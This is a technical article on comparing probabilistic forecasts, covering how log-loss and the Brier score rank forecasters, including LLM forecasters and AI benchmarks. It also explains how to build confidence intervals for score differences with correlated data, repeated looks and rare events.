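| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0 places | 0 places |
| 4 | 0.983 | 14 places | 13 places |
| 6 | 0.968 | 19 places | 18 places |
| 8 | 0.956 | 22 places | 22 places |

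The average correlation never fell below 0.92, even in groups of ten, but individuals can still change rank substantially. With eight outcomes, a fifth of the forecasters move at least 22 places out of 200 when the scorer switches from the log score to the quadratic one.

The simulation probably understates the disagreement, because every simulated forecaster gave the actual outcome at least as much probability as an equal split across the possible outcomes would. The simulation therefore contains no confident wrong forecasts, which log-loss and the Brier score treat most differently.

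### Exams, share prices and weather

Bickel also had real forecasts from a graduate course in decision analysis at Stanford. The midterm exam had 15 multiple-choice questions with four options each, and students gave a probability to every option. Their teachers used the log score, and Bickel rescored five years of exams, taken by 1,030 students, with the other rules.

The rank correlation between the quadratic and log scores ranged from 0.906 to 0.999 on individual questions and was 0.991 on the whole exam, so the choice of rule hardly affected the final ranking. Close agreement was to be expected here, since most students gave the right answer a high probability and their scores bunched near the top.

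The choice of rule mattered more on single questions. On one question, a tenth of the class would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class size under the quadratic score. Bickel also looked for students who would have matched or beaten a classmate's quadratic score despite giving the right answer less probability. The largest such difference in probability was 14 percentage points, and on one question 28% of the class would have been involved in such a case.

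Staël von Holstein found weaker agreement in two experiments published in 1970. In the first, 72 people forecast share prices by dividing their probability among five ranges. The rank correlation between their quadratic and log scores varied from 0.768 to 0.938 over ten sessions and was 0.864 for the average over all ten. Bickel's simulation gave about 0.97 for this number of outcomes. The forecasts in the experiment were much worse than the simulated ones, which probably explains the difference. Only 3 of the 72 people had a better average score than someone who always gave each range 20%.

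In the second experiment, 30 people made weather forecasts with three to eight possible outcomes, and the correlation was 0.876. Staël von Holstein concluded that the rules gave essentially the same rankings. But Bickel noticed in the published results that one person ranked 11 places higher under the quadratic score than under the log score, and 15 places higher under the spherical score. Another ranked 9 places lower under both.

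These comparisons rescore forecasts that people made under one rule, but a different rule might have changed the forecasts. A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best average score. A student who dislikes risk does better by moving her probabilities towards an equal split. Bickel calculated that she should move them by less than 4 percentage points when the stakes are a tenth of her risk tolerance, a measure of how large a gamble she is comfortable with. When the stakes equal her risk tolerance, she should move them by up to about 20 percentage points. The adjustment was usually smallest under the log score, although its worst score is unlimited. In a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson, which Bickel cites, people gave similar answers under all three rules, but the size of the rewards affected their answers.

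### World events

In *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, Merkle and Steyvers tested whether the choice of score matters for yes/no questions. Bickel's two-outcome result might suggest that it doesn't. They used forecasts of world events that members of the public made on a website. Forecasters chose their own questions, so few had answered the same ones, and the largest comparison of individuals used ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21 yes/no questions.

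The rank correlation between the forecasters' Brier scores and log-losses was only 0.15. Merkle and Steyvers also used a rule from the beta family with α = 9 and β = 3, which gives the most weight to users who act at a probability of around 75%. Scores under this rule had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the Brier scores and 0.31 with the log-losses. The table shows the ranks of five of the ten forecasters.

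| Forecaster | Brier score (rank) | Log-loss (rank) | Rank under α = 9, β = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.09 (1) | 0.61 (3) | 2 |
| 1 | 0.16 (3) | 1.08 (10) | 3 |
| 5 | 0.17 (4) | 0.49 (1) | 5 |
| 6 | 0.20 (5) | 1.00 (9) | 6 |
| 7 | 0.20 (6) | 0.58 (2) | 1 |

Forecaster 1 ranked third by Brier score but last by log-loss, because this person tended to give extreme probabilities and was sometimes wrong. A log-loss of 1.08 over 21 questions totals 22.7 nats. Giving a probability of one in a thousand to three outcomes that then occurred would account for 20.7 of those nats, but would add only 3.0 points to the summed Brier score.

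One reckless forecaster accounts for only part of the mismatch between the Brier score and log-loss. Without forecaster 1, the correlation between the two scores rises only to 0.38. Compared with always forecasting 50%, eight of the ten forecasters showed skill on the Brier score, but only three did on log-loss.

Ten people and 21 questions are too few to show how often such disagreements occur, and Merkle and Steyvers warn that the correlations might change less in a larger group. In a different analysis, they compared each of 624 people who had answered at least eight questions with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen.

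Under the Brier score, the average forecast beat 519 of the 624 forecasters, or 83%. Under a rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333, or 53%, so the usual advantage of a crowd over its members almost disappeared. This rule gives most weight to users who act when the risk reaches about 10%. Most of the questions were about whether something would change, such as a country's leader. The average forecast was good at predicting that nothing would change, but it gave low probabilities to some changes that happened, and the rule penalizes this heavily.

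Log-loss and the Brier score agreed in this comparison. The average beat just over 80% of individuals under both, as it did under every rule with α equal to β. Merkle and Steyvers don't recommend the rule that reversed the result, and it hardly distinguishes between forecasts above about 70%. They advise fixing the ratio α/(α + β) first, based on how bad false alarms are relative to misses. When that ratio was between 0.2 and 0.8, the choice among rules with the same ratio usually had little effect on their conclusions.

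### One model trained with five rules

Scoring rules are also used to train forecasters, and the choice of rule might matter more there. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the language model GPT-OSS-120B with five strictly proper rules. They used 7,076 yes/no questions about news events that had already resolved, and gave the model only articles published before a cut-off date. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and training made those that scored better than the average of the eight more likely and the others less likely.

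They then tested each copy on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question. The beta rules below give most weight to thresholds around 20% (α = 2, β = 8) and 50% (α = β = 8). Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the forecasts and the observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten groups.

| Training rule | Log-loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
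| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log-loss | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 4.3 |
| Brier score | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 5.7 |
| Beta, α = 2, β = 8 | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 4.5 |
| Spherical score | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 5.4 |
| Beta, α = β = 8 | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 9.5 |
| No training | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 11.0 |

For comparison, always forecasting the test set's base rate of 28.5% would score 0.598 on log-loss and 0.204 on the Brier score. The two scores rank the six models the same way, except that the first two models swap places, each doing best on the score used to train it.

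That result did not hold in other versions of the test. With one forecast per question instead of five, the Brier-trained model was slightly better than the log-trained one on both scores. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times with different random seeds, the log-trained models averaged better on both scores, with 0.5126 against 0.5242 for log-loss and 0.1651 against 0.1662 for the Brier score. The two sets of runs overlapped on the Brier score, and on log-loss the worst log-trained run (0.5184) was only just better than the best Brier-trained run (0.5195).

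The difference in calibration held up better. Over the three runs, the average calibration error was 4.3 points for log-loss training and 6.6 for Brier training, although one log-trained run had an error of 6.3. In a statistical model of the forecasts, more of the Brier-trained model's improvement came from information about the outcomes, while more of the log-trained model's came from a reduction in random variation. This pattern held across the seeds and suggests that averaging several forecasts, which reduces random variation, would help the Brier-trained model more.

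The experiment provides little evidence about the cases in which log-loss and the Brier score differ most. Turtel and colleagues set a floor of 0.001, which limited the penalty for confident misses. Events happened in 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, so this was not a test of rare events. The Brier-trained model also used more than twice as many words and symbols per forecast as the log-trained one, so the scoring rule may not be the only reason the models differed.

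### What benchmarks and tournaments publish

Tournament organizers choose between the scores partly by which events matter to them. Metaculus uses log scores because forecasting rare events with large consequences is one of its main goals. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, users found it unintuitive that raw log scores are never positive on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. The site therefore publishes a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with one that splits probability equally among the possible answers, and a Peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts on the same question.

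Good Judgment Open compares each person's Brier score with the community's. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that this gives people a reason to answer only the questions on which they think they know more than the community.

Benchmarks for AI forecasters use the Brier score more often than log-loss. *Foresight Arena* (2026) uses it instead of trading profit because an agent can raise its profit by betting more on near-certain events, whether or not it forecasts well. This reason applies equally to log-loss, which is also strictly proper.

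Prophet Arena, a benchmark based on questions from the prediction market Kalshi, scores forecasts by Brier score, calibration error and the return from betting on them. Its designers, Yang, Mahns and colleagues, argue in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) that no single measure is enough. They tested 23 models on 1,367 events. Among the five models they highlight, GPT-5 came first on Brier score and market return, while Claude Sonnet 4 came third on Brier score but first on calibration. GPT-5 and the second-placed model, Grok-4, had Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.189, each with a margin of error of about 0.005, so their order on that score was uncertain.

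Calibration can rank forecasters differently from both log-loss and the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal election with 100 cardinals and a yes/no question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1% and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to five favourites, including the winner, and 0.5% to everyone else, so her calibration is worse. But her mean log-loss is lower (0.032 against 0.056), and so is her Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing at least the Brier score, calibration and the log score.

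*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy, Brier score and log-loss for models tested in six settings, from working without tools to searching the live web. Two versions of Gemini answered the same questions as each other, as did two versions of DeepSeek. In all twelve comparisons within these pairs, the model with the better Brier score also had the better log-loss.

The scores differed much more on which setting was best for a given model. The table shows Gemini 3 Flash's results on the same 108 questions.

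| What the model could use | Brier score | Log-loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its own knowledge | 0.244 | 0.926 |
| Its own knowledge and a diagram of causes | 0.214 | 0.639 |
| News up to the forecast date | 0.203 | 0.671 |
| News up to the forecast date and a diagram of causes | 0.242 | 0.934 |
| News up to the day before the outcome | 0.182 | 0.803 |
| The live web | 0.115 | 1.774 |

Live web access gave the model its best Brier score and by far its worst log-loss. The model was right 88% of the time, which is about 13 mistakes in 108 questions. If the log-loss of 1.774 is an average over all 108, those mistakes would have to average almost 15 nats each, which corresponds to a probability below one in a million for the actual outcome. With a floor of 0.001 on probabilities, they could have added at most 0.83 to the mean. The assessment of live web access therefore depends heavily on how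 the scorer treats near-zero probabilities.

### When the scores agree

Log-loss and the Brier score usually agree on yes/no questions when the probabilities are moderate. For small errors, the log-loss gap is about 1/(2p(1 − p)) times the Brier gap, where p is the true probability. This factor is 2.0 when p is 50%, 2.4 at 30% or 70%, and 5.6 at 10%.

If every question has a true probability between 30% and 70%, log-loss multiplies all the Brier gaps by nearly the same number, so it can reverse two forecasters' expected Brier ranking only if their average Brier gaps are within about 19% of each other. If the true probabilities range from 10% to 90%, it can reverse the ranking even when one average gap is 2.8 times the other.

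The rules also agree more when forecasters are scored on more cases, because one unlucky miss matters less. On the Stanford exam, for example, the correlation was higher for all 15 questions together than for most of them separately. But more cases don't remove a disagreement that comes from a forecaster's habits, such as understating rare risks.

The mix of questions can also decide the ranking. Paleka and colleagues describe a test in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern rarer events. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the coin tosses. Another always gives the base rate for the rare events but improves her Brier score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, for example by giving her favoured side 82% and being right 82% of the time.

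| Base rate of the rarer events | Brier score, rare-event expert | Brier score, coin-toss expert | Log-loss, rare-event expert | Log-loss, coin-toss expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.125 | 0.099 | 0.347 | 0.338 |
| 10% | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.347 | 0.401 |

At the 5% base rate in Paleka and colleagues' example, both scores favour the coin-toss expert, although log-loss does so only narrowly. At 10%, log-loss favours the rare-event expert, while the Brier score still favours the coin-toss expert. The two scores rank the experts differently whenever the base rate of the rarer events is between about 5.6% and 11.3%.

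## Confidence intervals for a difference in log-loss

A forecaster who leads on a few hundred questions may fall behind on the next few hundred. A confidence interval for the difference between two mean log-losses shows how much of the lead could be due to luck. The interval is easy to compute, but it will be wrong if the analyst treats correlated losses as independent.

### Paired differences

Suppose Fay and Gus forecast the same 1,000 yes/no questions. On the 500 easy ones, Fay gives one answer 95% and Gus gives it 90%, and that answer is correct 475 times. On the 500 hard ones, Fay gives one answer 60% and Gus gives it 50%, and that answer is correct 300 times.

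| Questions | Fay's probability of what happened | Gus's probability of what happened | Fay's log-loss | Gus's log-loss | Gus's minus Fay's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 475 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.051 | 0.105 | 0.054 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.996 | 2.303 | −0.693 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.511 | 0.693 | 0.182 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| Mean | | | 0.436 | 0.454 | 0.018 |
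| Standard deviation | | | 0.531 | 0.415 | 0.182 |
| Standard error | | | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.0057 |
| 95% interval | | | 0.403 to 0.469 | 0.428 to 0.480 | 0.007 to 0.030 |

The last column holds the paired differences. On question i the difference dᵢ is the logarithm of Fay's probability divided by Gus's. If d̄ is the mean of the N differences, then

s² = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²/(N − 1)

standard error = s/√N

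and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below d̄ to 1.96 above it.

The interval for the difference excludes zero, so 1,000 questions are enough to separate Fay from Gus, even though their own intervals overlap for most of their length. An upset raises both forecasters' losses at once. On the 25 easy questions that went the wrong way, each of them lost more than 2.3 nats, and over all the questions their losses have a correlation of 0.96. This shared variation widens each forecaster's own interval but cancels in the difference. If Fay and Gus had answered different questions, there would be no shared variation to cancel, and each would need nearly 14,000 questions to give an equally narrow interval for the difference.

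Even with separate questions, checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference. Two 95% intervals with equal standard errors stop overlapping when the means are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.77 is enough for significance at the 5% level. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) warns against this common mistake and recommends calculating the interval for the comparison you care about.

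### What the interval estimates

The interval estimates the expected difference in log-loss on questions of the same kinds, in the same mix, as the ones tested. If many analysts each collected 1,000 such questions and calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the expected difference. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that Fay is better, because that probability also depends on what we believed about her beforehand. The Bayes factor is about 100 million in her favour here, but it compares only the hypothesis that her probabilities are exactly right with the hypothesis that Gus's are.

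Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, aim at a narrower target, the average expected difference on the very questions asked. If question i has a true probability pᵢ, the expected difference is KL(pᵢ‖Gus) − KL(pᵢ‖Fay), because the entropy is common to both. Only the outcomes are random, and for log-loss the variance of dᵢ is

δᵢ² × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

where δᵢ is the difference between the two forecasts in log-odds. Nobody knows pᵢ, but pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never more than ¼, so using ¼ gives a safe interval.

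For Fay and Gus, this safe interval runs from −0.0002 to 0.037 and now includes zero. The method uses ¼ for pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on every question, which is correct only when the probability is one half, while the easy questions have a value of about 0.05. It therefore widens the interval a little for questions with probabilities near one half and a lot for rare events. Lai and colleagues applied it to almost two years of US National Weather Service rain forecasts for Queens, New York. The Brier score was worse by 0.021 ± 0.010 for forecasts made two days ahead than for those made one day ahead. The difference between four and five days ahead was 0.010, within its margin of 0.011.

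A confidence interval calculated from past outcomes can mislead about future ones, because the forecasters' relative performance may change. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, simulate 10,000 outcomes in which one forecaster pulls ahead between the 2,000th and the 6,000th and the other is better from then on. An interval calculated at the 6,000th outcome could be correct about the outcomes so far and still favor the wrong forecaster for the remaining 4,000.

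The calculation also treats the forecasts as fixed. If a model's parameters are estimated from limited data, a different sample would have produced different forecasts. Harris, Martin and colleagues (2017), in *Construction and Visualization of Optimal Confidence Sets for Frequentist Distributional Forecasts*, found with US stock-market data that this uncertainty in the parameters can reverse the sign of the difference in log score between two models.

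### The Diebold–Mariano statistic and the bootstrap

Fay's lead divided by its standard error is 3.2, well above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. This ratio is the simplest case of the statistic that the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed in 1995 for comparing forecasts. The general version allows for related cases. If γₖ is the covariance between differences k places apart in the sequence, and γ₀ is their variance, then

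DM = d̄ / √((γ₀ + 2γ₁ + 2γ₂ + …)/N)

The analyst estimates the γₖ from the data and cuts off the sum, or shrinks its later terms, because estimates for distant pairs are mostly noise. The method assumes that the average difference is approximately normally distributed and that the statistical properties of the differences stay the same throughout the sample.

The paired bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling:

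1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, and keep both forecasters' losses on each question together.
2. Calculate the mean difference.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the means.

For Fay and Gus, the bootstrap means would have a standard deviation of 0.0057, the same as the standard error from the formula. Much of their variation comes from how many of the 25 easy upsets each draw includes. Those upsets are 2.5% of the questions but account for 38% of the variance. Drawing the two forecasters' losses separately would break the pairs and bring back the wide interval. The bootstrap also can't draw upsets that aren't in the data, which matters most when there are few events.

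### When cases are related

When one event settles many questions, as one election settles fifty state forecasts, those questions should be treated as one cluster. The standard error is then calculated by summing dᵢ − d̄ within each cluster, adding the squares of these totals, taking the square root and dividing by N. The bootstrap should draw whole clusters instead of single questions.

If each cluster has m questions and the differences within it have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If Fay and Gus's questions came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, the variance would be 2.8 times as large, and the interval would run from about zero to 0.037. Both methods need many clusters. If all the questions come from a single election night, the deviations within that one cluster add up to zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

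Successive days need different treatment because they don't fall into clear groups. If the correlation between differences one, two, three and more days apart is ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, the variance of the mean grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.6, that factor is 4, so the correct interval is twice as wide, and Fay's lead of 0.018 would no longer be significant. A nominal 90% interval that ignored the correlation would contain the true value only 59% of the time.

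The moving-block bootstrap preserves such runs by drawing blocks of consecutive days and joining them until the sample is as long as the original. Blocks that are too short break up the dependence, and blocks that are too long leave too few to choose from. Pohle and colleagues suggest a length of three times the fourth root of N, with the root rounded down first, which gives 15 for 1,000 cases. They also advise trying other lengths. For neighbouring places, each draw takes all the places for a day together, so forty weather stations hit by the same storm are resampled as a group.

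Dependence between outcomes doesn't always require a correction. If both forecasters know every earlier outcome when they make the next forecast, the differences in log-loss deviate from their expected values by uncorrelated amounts, however persistent the weather is. Lai and colleagues rely on this, so their interval for the observed days needs no correction. An interval meant to apply to other days does need one, because a model can have good and bad spells.

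### Cross-validation

Analysts with little data often use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They split the cases into, say, ten folds, fit the model on nine, score it on the tenth, and repeat until every fold has served as the test. Each case then has a score from a model that never saw it, but the usual formula for the standard error may not be valid for these scores, because the models share training data.

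The scores are not independent, because each case also helps to train nine of the ten models. Any two of those models share eight-ninths of their training data, so an odd sample affects them all. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula can estimate the variance of the result without bias for every kind of data. The variance is hard to estimate because an error shared by all the folds doesn't affect the differences between them, and one run of cross-validation gives only one example of that error.

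The resulting intervals can be much too narrow. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated 90 cases with 1,000 possible predictors, of which four mattered. Their 90% intervals for the prediction error missed the true value 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. This is a hard test because there are so many predictors and so few cases, and the intervals may do better with larger samples.

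Bates and colleagues also proved that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the error of the model you fitted less well than the average error of the models the same method would produce from other samples. It is therefore better for choosing between methods than between two finished models. They propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure inside the data to estimate the missing variance. It brought the intervals' error rate close to 10% in many of their examples, but it requires a great many model fits, a burden that *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) aims to reduce.

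### Many comparisons at once

A study that compares forecasts at eight time horizons for three variables calculates 24 intervals. If each has a 90% chance of containing its true value and they are independent, the chance that all 24 do is 8%. Pohle and colleagues therefore calculate simultaneous bands, a set of intervals wide enough to contain all the true values together 90% of the time.

The Bonferroni band divides the permitted error probability equally among the comparisons. For eight comparisons at the 90% level, each interval extends 2.50 standard errors each way instead of 1.64. The sup-t band finds its multiplier by bootstrap. It records the largest error across the comparisons in each resample, measured in standard errors, and takes the value that 90% of resamples stay below. When the comparisons are closely related, this band is narrower than the Bonferroni band.

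They apply the bands mainly to skill scores, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a benchmark's loss. Fay's skill relative to Gus is 1 − 0.436/0.454, or 4%. This percentage makes sense for discrete outcomes because a perfect forecast scores zero. For temperatures and other continuous quantities, log-loss has no natural zero, so the percentage is meaningless and the bands should be computed for the plain difference in loss.

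Pohle and colleagues tested the bands on simulated scores with known true values. The table shows how often nominal 90% bands contained every true skill score in simulations with 400 time points.

| Method | 1 comparison, independent times | 1 comparison, correlation 0.6 | 24 comparisons, independent times | 24 comparisons, correlation 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate intervals, ignoring time | 91% | 57% | 27% | 0% |
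| Separate intervals, block bootstrap | 90% | 86% | 25% | 16% |
| Sup-t band, block bootstrap | 90% | 86% | 85% | 74% |
| Bonferroni band, block bootstrap | 90% | 86% | 89% | 81% |

The 57% is close to the 59% that the formula for successive days predicts. No method reaches 90% coverage when the scores are strongly related over time, because the block bootstrap underestimates the variance. Pohle and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni band for time series because its extra width partly offsets this. With only 100 time points, the band's coverage of the 24 comparisons falls to 62%.

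Their main example compares two models of US growth, inflation and interest rates over 116 quarters, one with parameters that change over time and one with fixed parameters. The flexible model's probabilistic forecasts were about 15% better one quarter ahead. Intervals that ignored dependence were very narrow, and allowing for it roughly doubled their width. The simultaneous band was wider still, from 6% to 24% at one quarter ahead, and the advantage was significant only up to three quarters ahead. Averaged over all eight horizons, the improvement was 6%, with an interval from −2% to 15%.

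### Looking more than once

People who run a forecasting contest usually watch the scores as they come in, and may stop when the lead looks convincing. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size fixed in advance, and each further look raises the chance that at least one interval misses it. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 cases. A standard test at the 5% level, with extra looks after 150, 300 and 450 cases, wrongly found a difference 12% of the time. Other schedules raised the figure to as much as 15%. They point out that false positives also become more common when researchers try a method on a small part of the data and continue only if the results look promising.

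Their alternative works like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets against the claim that Gus's forecasts are at least as good as Fay's. If the claim is true, the odds give her no expected profit, and her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. She can therefore check her total after every question and stop whenever she likes.

On a hard question, Fay's 60% has a better expected log-loss than Gus's 50% if the true probability is above 55.0%. A sceptic who trusts Fay's forecast multiplies her money by 0.6/0.550 = 1.09 if Fay's side is right and by 0.4/0.450 = 0.89 if it is wrong. On an easy question, the break-even probability is 92.8% and the multiples are 1.02 and 0.69. She has about £98 after all 1,000 questions, which is strong evidence against the claim.

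This freedom to stop makes the test more conservative. The inverse of her winnings, 0.010, serves as a p-value, while the ordinary one-sided test gives about 0.0007 if the number of questions was fixed in advance. She has also rejected only the strong claim that Gus was at least as good on every question. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who is slightly better than her rival on Sundays and much worse on all other days. Enough Sundays would refute the claim that the rival is always at least as good, even though the rival is clearly the one to follow.

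Choe and Ramdas instead estimate the average difference so far. They calculate a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that every one contains the true average up to that point. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. If the differences followed a bell curve of known spread, and the analyst tuned the sequence to be narrowest at 1,000 cases, the interval at 1,000 cases would extend 3.04 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. The interval for Fay's lead would then run from 0.001 to 0.036. Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019 and found that bookmakers' odds had a better average Brier score than the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027.

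Choe and Ramdas's main method requires a limit on the size of each difference, but differences in log-loss have no limit. Henzi and Ziegel's bets avoid the problem as long as no forecast is exactly 0 or 1, because they scale each stake to the two forecasts. One of Choe and Ramdas's solutions is to cap the loss, but they note that the score is then no longer proper, the same flaw as in FluSight's cap. A floor on the forecasts would meet the requirement without this flaw. A floor of 0.001 limits each difference to 6.9 nats, but a limit that large widens the intervals when there are few cases.

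Another solution, from the statistician Robert Winkler, divides each difference by the most the forecaster could have gained over the rival on that question. The result is never above 1 but has no lower limit, so it gives only a one-sided bound. For the baseball forecasts scored by log-loss, the bound again put FiveThirtyEight behind the bookmakers.

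## What the intervals miss when events are few

The interval for Fay's lead over Gus was usable partly because more than 200 of their 1,000 questions went against the answer she favoured. When nearly all the outcomes are the same, the same formulas can give an interval that is far too narrow or has zero width.

### A hundred quiet cases

Forecaster A always says 1% and forecaster B always says 0.1%. If 100 cases pass without an event, B's log-loss is lower than A's by 0.00905 on every case. Because the 100 paired differences are equal, the standard error of their mean is zero, and the usual 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.00905 to 0.00905. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample is 100 copies of the same number.

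A sounder interval starts from the event rate. If the true rate is r, A's expected lead over B is

2.312r − 0.00905

because each event moves the total 2.303 nats towards A and each quiet case moves it 0.00905 towards B. The largest rate at which 100 quiet cases still have a 2.5% chance solves (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives r = 3.6%. The 95% interval for the event rate is therefore 0 to 3.6%, and the interval for A's lead is −0.009 to 0.075. It includes zero, so the data don't settle which forecaster is better.

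Clopper and Pearson published this kind of interval in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation. The table compares it with the usual interval for other numbers of events.

| Events in 100 cases | A's mean lead | Usual 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.009 | −0.009 to −0.009 | −0.009 to 0.075 |
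| 1 | 0.014 | −0.031 to 0.059 | −0.008 to 0.117 |
| 2 | 0.037 | −0.027 to 0.101 | −0.003 to 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.060 | −0.017 to 0.138 | 0.005 to 0.188 |

With one event, the usual interval reaches down to −0.031, although A can't trail by more than 0.009 per case, however rare the event is. With three events, the exact interval favours A, but the usual one is inconclusive. The usual interval is symmetric, but the uncertainty about a rate estimated from one or two events is mostly upward.

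If A is right, 37% of such tests contain no event, and the usual 95% interval then misses the true difference of 0.014. Across all such tests, the interval contains the true difference only 63% of the time.

A better formula can't fix the test when there are no events. If the true rate is 3%, 100 cases will pass without an event 4.8% of the time, so a method that ruled out 3% whenever 100 cases had no events would be wrong more often than the 2.5% allowed on that side. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) uses a general form of this argument for any quantity confined to a known range. The exact interval favours B only after 941 consecutive cases without an event.

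### Counting events, not cases

How many cases would it take to show that A is better, if A is right? Under either score, the expected lead is proportional to p − b, where p is the true rate and b is the rate at which the two forecasters tie, 0.39% for log-loss and 0.55% for the Brier score. The standard deviation of one paired difference is √(p(1 − p)) times the same constant, so the constant cancels. The expected lead equals two standard errors when

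N = 4p(1 − p)/(p − b)²

With p = 1%, the expected score difference between A and B reaches two standard errors at about 1,070 cases for log-loss and 1,960 for the Brier score. The table repeats the calculation for rarer events, where A's forecast is again correct and B's is again a tenth of the true probability.

| True rate | Cases, log-loss | Events expected | Cases, Brier score | Events expected |
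| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1,070 | 11 | 1,960 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 10,800 | 11 | 19,700 | 20 |
| One in a million | 10.8 million | 11 | 19.8 million | 20 |

A test set of a million cases with two events in it is a small test set.

These figures are also somewhat low. A's actual lead will be smaller than expected about half the time, so an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly twice as many cases, or about 21 events for log-loss and 38 for the Brier score.

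Log-loss needs fewer cases here because B errs by understating the risk. If B is right, the Brier score needs fewer, since its exact interval favours B after 669 cases without an event, compared with 941 for log-loss.

Earthquake researchers meet this problem whenever they test forecasts only on the large earthquakes that matter most. *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) compares two versions of a standard earthquake model, one of which lets the background rate of earthquakes vary from place to place. Raising the minimum magnitude left fewer earthquakes to score, and the mean difference in log-likelihood between the versions shrank while its sampling variance grew. With a coarser map and a higher minimum magnitude, the better version's running lead became erratic instead of rising steadily.

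Dividing the map into smaller cells adds cases but no earthquakes, so it can help show which model puts the earthquakes in the right places but not which one predicts the right number of them.

### An earthquake test with 10,000 cells

Serafini and colleagues, in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, calculated how often data this sparse can separate two forecasts. They consider 10,000 map cells with the same small chance of an earthquake. One forecast gives each cell a probability of 0.001, and the other gives a third of that. They compute the exact interval for the earthquake rate, convert it into an interval for the score difference, and choose a forecast only if that interval excludes zero.

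| True probability | Score | Chooses 0.001 | Chooses a third of 0.001 | Can't choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | Log-loss | 0.303 | 0.0005 | 0.696 |
| 0.001 | Brier score | 0.208 | 0.0005 | 0.791 |
| A third of 0.001 | Log-loss | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.845 |
| A third of 0.001 | Brier score | 0.000 | 0.155 | 0.845 |

Even with 10,000 cells and a threefold difference between the forecasts, the most likely result is no decision. Wrong choices are very rare, as the exact interval is designed to ensure.

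The higher forecast gets the better log-loss if at least 12 earthquakes occur, but the better Brier score only if at least 13 do. The two scores therefore disagree only when exactly 12 occur, and the probability of that result is the gap between 0.303 and 0.208.

With 20,000 cells, when the higher forecast is true, the same method chooses it 53% of the time under log-loss and 36% under the Brier score. When the lower forecast is true, the method chooses it 35% of the time under log-loss and 50% under the Brier score, so neither score is more sensitive in general.

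The main target of the study was a third score, the parimutuel gambling score, which seismologists had used to rank forecasts in an international testing programme. In each cell every forecaster stakes one unit, split between "earthquake" and "no earthquake" according to her probabilities, and those who staked more on the actual outcome take a larger share of the pool. If forecaster i says pᵢ, the average forecast is p̄ and the true probability is p, her expected profit is

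(pᵢ − p̄)(p − p̄)/(p̄(1 − p̄))

This score is proper with two forecasters, but not with three or more, or when researchers use it to compare each forecast with a common reference. Suppose the reference is 0.005 and the true probability is 0.001. A forecaster who says 0.001 expects a profit of 0.00134 per cell, while one who says a third of that expects 0.00146. Because the reference is too high, the lowest forecast wins the most in nearly every cell. In the test with 10,000 cells, this score almost never selected the true forecast and selected the wrong one a third of the time, a problem that an exact interval can't fix.

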